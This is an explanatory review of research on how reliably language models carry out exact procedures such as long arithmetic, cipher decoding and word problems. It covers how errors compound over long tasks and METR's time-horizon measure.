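Writing the ones digit first helps because the model can then handle one carry at a time. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) mentions earlier work in which models with only about 10 million parameters mastered addition and subtraction using reversed digits.

Each written step also has to be small enough for the model to do in one go. Kasliwal trained models of a similar size to divide by one-digit numbers. At first, the written solutions required the model to guess large multiples of the divisor. The improved version followed the school method. For 3,024 ÷ 6, the model divides 30 by 6, brings down the 2, then brings down the 4, and gets 504. Accuracy rose from 4.0% to 86.7%. The new format may not explain the whole gain, because Kasliwal also changed the order in which the model learned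 the operations. The 4.0% figure also comes from only 25 problems.

The model still failed at multiplication. It multiplied single digits correctly, but the written format then required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. Better steps had made numbers of familiar length much easier to handle, but the models did not learn a rule that worked for longer ones. When Kasliwal tested them on four-digit numbers, which were longer than any in their training, accuracy was 0%.

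A model that writes out its steps can do better on problems with a long carry than on problems that only look as if they have one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests three versions of a model on problems with different patterns of carrying. The versions got between 96.8% and 100% right when a carry crossed every digit, but between 65.6% and 73.8% when the digits only suggested a long carry. This suggests that the models partly rely on how a problem looks, though the problems with full carries may also have been easier because they were so regular.

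### Long sums in early 2026

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 random problems for each length. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 stayed between about 70% and 100%. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python program. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the program or from copying the result incorrectly.

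The models were told to write only the answer, but some are reasoning models and may have worked through the sum in a hidden chain of thought. The scores therefore don't clearly measure either immediate answers or written reasoning.

Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. Together, these explain 92.4% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those from GPT-5.

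We would expect a model that has trouble with positions to make misalignment errors. GPT-5's accuracy also depended on how its tokens divided the numbers. Its tokens hold up to three digits, and it did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that all the tokens were the same length. Wen and colleagues' theory of estimated carries would predict close carry errors.

Bie and colleagues also tested whether a model has the same chance, *p*, of an error at every close carry. If so, it gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has 15 close carries, so a model with *p* = 2% would get it right about 74% of the time. Gemma 3 27B's errors fitted this formula well, but several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts. A steady error rate looks more like one method applied inaccurately to every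 column than like a collection of memorised cases. Bie and colleagues still conclude that the models haven't found a reliable way to add.

### Multiplication and addition since then

Newer models have improved quickly. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal online test, gives each model the same seven multiplications five times. The problems range from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

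Seven fixed problems can't show much about multiplication in general. A model that failed on a third of similar problems would still have about a 6% chance of getting all seven right, and repeating each problem five times mainly tests whether the model is consistent. The problems had also been public for a year, and several have memorable digits, so models may have seen the answers. The comparison with 2025, when no model solved the hardest problem, is also unreliable because the earlier test rounded the expected answer to that problem and could have marked a correct answer as wrong.

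There is better evidence from random problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), from April, reports that leading models were more than 50% accurate on multiplications of up to eight digits but that all models failed at 15. By the end of October, this was out of date. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 sums and products, with 20 problems of each length. The leading models used a high reasoning setting, and each could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 20 for the longer problems:

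| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 10-digit products | 15-digit products | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
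| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the four models at the top can't have memorized the answers. They must have a procedure that works on new numbers, at least up to this length. But 20 correct answers out of 20 don't prove that the procedure is reliable, because a model that fails 10% of the time would get that score about one time in eight.

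GLM-5.3 may have scored low because its method, though sound, took too many tokens to write out. It ran out of tokens on all the 1,000-digit sums and on all 18 of the 20-digit products that it missed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their seven wrong answers were complete and looked like the correct ones, but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

### Can testing establish a general rule?

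Mohsenvand also proved, in the proof checker Lean, that no finite set of tests can guarantee a model's accuracy at every length if the model reads its own earlier steps. The proof constructs a very simple model in which one attention head adds to the score of a wrong answer. This addition grows with the length of the text, but the wrong answer outscores the right one only on texts longer than any in the tests, so the model passes them all. A trained model needn't have this flaw, but tests alone can't rule it out.

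The guarantee becomes possible if each step depends only on a small part of the problem. Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to do arithmetic on a grid while seeing only three cells at a time. For addition, these cells contain a carry (blank or 1) and two digits (each 0–9 or blank), which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. All the operations together, including multiplication and division, have 2,446 possible views.

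Before this training, the model gave the correct output for only 12 of the views. Afterwards it was right on all of them, and it also solved all 220 problems in the comparison. Because longer numbers contain no new views, the model only has to learn a finite list of cases to be correct at every length. But an ordinary program carries out the rest of the procedure. It lays out the problem, chooses which cells to give the model and writes the results in the grid.

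## Does an exact task get the same answer however it is put?

Mohsenvand's small model receives only three cells of a grid at a time, so nothing else in the problem can affect its next step. An ordinary prompt contains much more, including names, a choice of wording and a task that may be familiar or strange. None of this affects a deterministic procedure, and neither does the plausibility of its result. Researchers can therefore test whether a model follows a rule by changing only these factors and checking whether its accuracy changes.

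### One cipher, 25 shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode it, we count back the same number of places. Someone who can decode messages with shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode one with a shift of 2.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, depended on the size of the shift. They told the model the shift, showed it an example and asked it to decode 100 sentences from a news site. At temperature zero, GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift. The three shifts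 it could handle are the most common on the web. Tutorials often use 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers.

The same thing happened with other simple tasks, and accuracy also depended on how likely the correct answer was as a piece of English:

| Task | Common task or likely answer | GPT-4 | Rare task or unlikely answer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
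| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Scrambled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Scrambled words | 53% |

The rare tasks do not seem to be inherently harder, even though reverse order could require an extra step. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which appear about equally often in web text. Spelling was not the problem either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the single-token words in a separate test.

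McCoy and colleagues also replaced one word in each sentence with an unlikely one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded this as "a bridge of their own". With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy", so the coded text shows which word is correct. In tests of this kind, GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentence more often than the correct one.

Bayes' rule offers a way to understand the error:

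P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer).

For a program that decodes perfectly, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so the second makes no difference. The second can matter when a model's decoding is slightly uncertain. Suppose that a model treats "bjy" as 20 times more likely to come from "owl" than from "own", but treats "own" as 1,000 times more likely than "owl" to follow "a bridge of their". It will then favour "own" by 50 to 1. If its decoding improves until the 20 becomes 2,000, it will favour "owl" by 2 to 1 and get this sentence right, but it could still fail on a word less likely than "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's errors look as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it does.

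*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes isolating such preferences by giving a small model a random string of letters and asking for the shift. All shifts are equally plausible for such a string, so if the model consistently favours one, the preference must come from the model.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

GPT-4 mostly gave its answers immediately. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, writes a hidden chain of thought, so it can count back through the alphabet one letter at a time. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave several of the tasks to an early version, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

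With o1-preview, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. But this was partly because the tests were too easy for it. In a harder test, where every word in a list began with "i", it was substantially more accurate at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded text with letters shifted by 12 or 13 places about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

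The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. Accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write more tokens before it gave an unlikely answer, and used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though its accuracy on the two was nearly the same.

One explanation is that the bias affects each step of the hidden reasoning. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that likelihood still influenced earlier models that wrote out their steps for shift ciphers. Another explanation is that o1 considers several chains of thought and prefers those that end in a plausible sentence. Because OpenAI hides the chains, McCoy and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They tested a model from September 2024, so we can infer little about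 current models from the size of the effect. Their results do show that training a model to reason reduced the bias without removing it.

### New names and numbers in old problems

School word problems are a different kind of test, because the model has to work out which calculation the text calls for. A popular collection called GSM8K contains over 8,000 of them, and many models may have seen the answers in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, which all wrote out their reasoning. These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

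| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

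Much of the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out that scores on different sets of 100 questions will vary by chance. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 4 percentage points.

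Scores from 71% to 87% would then be unremarkable. The gap of more than 12 points that Mirzadeh and colleagues highlighted between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets is about what we should expect. Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems than on the originals, and one did significantly better. Taking all the models together, they found weak evidence of a decline.

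The new problems may also have been harder. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that larger numbers in this template would cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points, from 86.6% to 82.1%, through arithmetic errors alone. Its accuracy actually fell by 5.9 points across all the templates. In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the declines would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

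Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models' results changed significantly, before correcting for running 20 tests. The numbers in the new problems were larger on average, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

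The remaining failures had no single cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python function to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the examples in its prompt listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests it had been mixing up which number belonged to which quantity. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the drops in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B except that the models were repeating patterns from training. So the original conclusion may be right about some small models from 2024, but the data don't support it for language models in general.

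### Is the irrelevant clause irrelevant?

The drops from irrelevant clauses are far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

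This is clearly a mistake, but other problems are less clear. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, and the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, since the donation seems to be there for a reason.

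*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post about tests run in March 2026, examined how much this ambiguity matters. The original problems with irrelevant clauses had not been released, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, which produced 945 usable problems. On these, the tested models' accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. However, GPT-5.5 judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the problems. On those, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by at most two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

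GPT-4o's result is the most informative, because the same model's accuracy fell by more than 30 points in the original study. The model hadn't changed, so the drop must have vanished because of the choice of problems rather than progress in AI. But if a clause tends to confuse language models, the model used as a filter may be more likely to label it ambiguous, which would remove exactly the problems that models fail. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would provide a stronger test.

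### Giving a model faulty working

A model that writes out its steps also has to continue from the earlier ones, whether or not they are correct. In *Fragile Thoughts* (March 2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the start of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. Each model received a correct version and one that the researchers had altered in one of five ways, with 100 problems for each kind of alteration.

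The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over all 13 models and separately for a small and a large one. The last column shows how much robustness rises, on a fitted line, when a model has ten times as many parameters. Robustness is a model's accuracy with the altered working divided by its accuracy with the correct working.

| Change to the working | Average fall | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 | Gain in robustness |
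|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 | 58 | 7 | 0.194 |
| Different units | 8.6 | 33 | 8 | 0.065 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 0.006 |

Wrong calculations did the most damage to small models, and their effect shrank the most as models grew. Extra steps hardly mattered at any size. Unit changes, such as giving a time in seconds instead of minutes, still caused errors in large models. But many of the problems ask only "How long will it take?", so some answers marked wrong may have been correct in another unit. The model sizes are also rough, because Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess how many parameters the commercial models have.

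The models responded differently when given wrong calculations. Given 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given $40 − $7 = $89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and continued with $33. An ordinary program given 54 at that point would also have returned 27, so the experiment measures whether a model checks the working it receives more than whether it can carry out the next step. These two abilities are hard to separate in a long calculation, where the model may have produced the faulty working itself.

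A false claim could also change how a model interpreted the question. In one problem, someone did 30 squats yesterday and adds 5 each day, and the model had to find the number for the day after tomorrow. Ministral 8B correctly answered 45. When the working included the remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, the model treated the daily increase as growing and answered 60, though it didn't use the false sum.

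### The same prompt, different answers

Even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers, including at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. The differences at temperature zero come from the way computers add numbers.

A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from a forum post about Thinking Machines' research, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Each forward pass includes a great many sums, usually with much smaller discrepancies.

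The order of the additions changes because services process requests from several users together, in a batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that the software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the forward pass can be deterministic for a given batch and still give one user different results on different occasions. Thinking Machines found that parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many people had blamed, were not the main cause.

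The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. If one has a probability of 0.4001 and the other 0.4000, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers may end up with little in common. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities themselves varied significantly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but negligibly near 0 or 1. A model that is almost certain of the next digit should therefore write the same digit in any batch. However, a long chain of thought contains many choices that are less certain, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that batch size and hardware can change the accuracy of reasoning models as well as their wording.

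Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. The lab then rewrote the three operations responsible (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

The fix makes models slower, by about 34% according to one software company's account of the experiment. LMSYS has built it into SGLang, its software for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that a single request that needs repeatable output can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. It suggests this may be why people use the method mostly for debugging and verification.

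Identical outputs can still all be wrong, as when a program always drops the same carry. If a model gets a sum right in 900 out of 1,000 runs, then after the fix it will get that sum right either every time or never. If GPT-4 gives "own" a much higher probability than "owl", it will write "own" in every batch, with or without the fix. The fix also doesn't make a model give the same answer to a reworded question, because different wording means different tokens and different calculations from the start.

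### Can a model have a rule and still be sensitive to wording?

If accuracy changes with the likelihood of the answer, something besides the rule must be affecting the output, but the model could still have learned the rule. It might have a correct method for decoding any shift cipher and still write "own" for "owl", because its decoding of the last letter is slightly uncertain and "own" is the more likely word in English.

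The pattern of errors can help distinguish these cases. A model with a general but imperfect method should do about equally well on neighbouring shifts, as o1-preview did on 12 and 13 when the answers were ordinary sentences. GPT-4 fell from 82% at a shift of 1 to 2% at a shift of 2, which is very hard to explain this way. It seems more likely that GPT-4 had learned the common shifts separately and had no usable method for the others, at least when it answered immediately.

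Word problems are less suitable for testing whether a model can follow rules. When an extra clause changes the model's answer, the model may have misunderstood the question and then carried out the wrong calculation without error. A fairer test would state the calculation outright and keep the numbers the same size, so that only the wording changed.

Equal accuracy on every version doesn't prove that a model has a general rule, either. There are only 25 shifts, so a model trained on all of them could do equally well on each by learning 25 separate tables. A cipher that replaces each letter according to a randomly scrambled alphabet would be a better test. It has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, far too many to learn one at a time, so a model that reliably decoded messages with new keys would have to be using the key in its prompt.

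## Do small errors make every long task fail?

A model that can decode a cipher with its key can still get an occasional letter wrong. If it gets each letter right 99% of the time, it will decode a ten-letter message perfectly in about 90% of attempts, but a thousand-letter message in only about one attempt in 23,000. Some critics conclude that language models can never be dependable on long tasks, while other researchers use the same arithmetic to argue that small gains in accuracy matter far more than they seem to.

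### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the pessimistic case in a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Most current language models are autoregressive, which means they base each new token on the text so far. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The formula holds "assuming independence of errors", according to NYU seminar slides quoted by the trade news site PPC Land.

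LeCun accepted that training could make *e* smaller. But in posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he said that training could not eliminate the problem and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive.

For a procedure, it makes more sense to count steps than tokens. Let *p* be the per-step accuracy, the probability that one step is right if everything before it was right. The chance of getting *n* steps right in a row is then

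*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 one-digit multiplications, plus additions. A model that was 99% accurate at each multiplication would get all 400 right less than 2% of the time. Yet in Mohsenvand's test from October 2026, four models got all 20 of their 20-digit multiplications right. If they used something like the school method, they must either be much more than 99% accurate at each step or catch some of their own mistakes.

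### One formula, two conclusions

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. They ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success drops to a chosen rate *s*, and call this number the horizon length, *H*. Setting *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

*H* ln *p* = ln *s*, so *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

These are the horizon lengths for three levels of accuracy and three success rates:

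| Per-step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

The formula supports LeCun's pessimism. Unless *p* is 1, the chance of success falls as the task gets longer. A model with 99.99% accuracy per step would complete 100,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. The table also shows that requiring higher reliability sharply reduces the number of steps a model can complete. A model that can do 6,931 steps with 50% success can do only 100 with 99% success.

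But the same formula also shows that small improvements in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is approximately ln 2 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the horizon ten times as long. To double the horizon from 8 steps to 16, then 32, then 64, accuracy has to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%, with each gain about half the size of the last. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made up of short tasks can therefore make progress appear to slow while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling.

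### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant and that errors are independent, meaning an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more or less likely. It also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might instead correct itself and drift back towards the truth. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but treats both assumptions as open questions, especially when another program verifies the model's output.

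If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a model completes 1,000 steps without error in about one in 23,000 attempts. Suppose instead that half of its attempts go perfectly, while in the other half each step is only 98% accurate. The average accuracy is still 99%, but the model completes all 1,000 steps in about half of its attempts.

Self-correction can change the result just as much. Suppose that a model makes an error on 1% of steps, and that once it has gone wrong, it has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. In the long run, as many attempts must go wrong at each step as recover. If *c* is the share of attempts that are on the right track, then

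0.01 × *c* = 0.10 × (1 − *c*), so *c* = 10/11, or about 91%.

This share doesn't shrink as the task gets longer. A model using a chain of thought can write a wrong number, correct it in a later step and still finish with the right answer, which it can't do when it answers immediately.

The formula can also overestimate reliability. If a model's accuracy drops as it works, the model will fail sooner than its performance on the first few steps suggests.

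### A task that needs no plan

A model that fails at a long task may have failed at planning, which is choosing the steps, or at execution, which is carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution.

The prompt contains a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers give the model one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If the first four words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the totals are 88, 57, −7 and −39. The model only has to look up each number, add it and keep track of the total, without deciding what to do next or recalling any facts.

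Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences of words. The models had to give each total immediately. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the sequences. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Its actual result corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so it must have been considerably less accurate on later turns than on the first.

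The models' main difficulty seems to be state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of values that change at each step. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed almost perfect over many turns. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

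Larger models lasted many more turns, although some of the smaller ones were already almost perfect on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were shrinking, but they tested at most four sizes from each family. The result fits nostalgebraist's prediction that larger models would mostly "de-noise" existing abilities, but contradicts the expectation that this would make little difference, since a small reduction in noise can decide whether a model finishes a long procedure.

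### Errors that lead to more errors

The falling accuracy has at least two possible causes. The prompt gets longer with every turn, and models often do worse with longer prompts, whatever the prompts contain. The prompt also collects the model's mistakes, which might lead it to make more.

To separate the effect of past mistakes from that of prompt length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. If the earlier answers are all correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from something other than past mistakes, most likely the length of the prompt. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes themselves also reduce accuracy.

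The scoring made this a fair test because a wrong total didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total should have been 57 but the prompt gave it as 60, the right answer after "doubt" (−64) was −4.

Both causes mattered. Even with a perfect history, the models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1. Larger models lost less accuracy, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed almost perfect. But every one of these models did worse as Sinha and colleagues added more errors to the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models larger didn't reduce it.

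They suggest that the effect comes from learning to predict text, since another wrong total is a likely continuation of a long list of wrong totals. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct solved examples. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the effect exists, not what causes it inside the network.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal seem to have found the opposite, since the larger models in their tests handled a wrong calculation much better than smaller ones. But those models could write out their reasoning, and the error was easy to spot in an equation such as 42 + 14 = 54. In the running-sum task, the models were given only a list of totals and had to answer immediately.

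Asking models to recheck the previous total before each new step helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the prompt. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better, because it left fewer of the models' old mistakes in the prompt. This works for a running sum, where the next step needs only the latest total, but not for a task that depends on information from much earlier turns.

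Self-conditioning may also affect more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed attempts by AI agents in three test environments. They found something similar, such as an agent repeating an earlier mistake until it got stuck, in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). These figures are rough because judging whether a step in such a task was wrong is often subjective.

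### Thinking before each answer

Training a model to reason stopped earlier errors from making later ones more likely, at least in this task. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each total were about equally accurate on turn 100 whether none or all of the earlier answers were wrong. Gemma 3 models, which Sinha and colleagues only prompted to write out their steps, still made more errors when earlier answers were wrong.

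Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may make the model less likely to simply continue a pattern. The software also deletes each chain of thought before the next turn, which may lead the model to treat each turn independently. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals. A model that does not use those totals has to add up the whole list again, so this way of avoiding self-conditioning may work only while all the words are still in the prompt.

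In another experiment, the researchers gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of this table shows the error rate per step that the *p*ⁿ formula would imply:

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately | fewer than 4 words | more than 1 in 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 words | under 1 in 440 |
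| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |

R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so most of the difference between the two models probably comes from the written reasoning and the training for it. The implied error rates are only illustrative, since a reasoning model may make more errors than these rates suggest and correct some of them. Sinha and colleagues also tested the leading models on only 20 to 50 lists.

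TC0 circuits can add up a list in parallel, so a future model might learn to do it without writing anything. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried multiplying a sequence of 2 × 2 grids of numbers, which TC0 circuits probably can't do. No model could multiply even two grids immediately, but models could again handle much longer sequences when they reasoned in writing.

All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones do better on similar work. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of the 20 thousand-digit sums right. If each column counts as one step, that implies about one error in 20,000 steps, but the estimate is very rough because it is based on only 20 problems.

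### From steps to hours

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing.

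METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates an AI agent's time horizon. People with an average of about five years' experience work on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is measured by how long people take, and agents usually finish much faster. The agents can run programs and read the error messages, so the measure describes a model working with tools.

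GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

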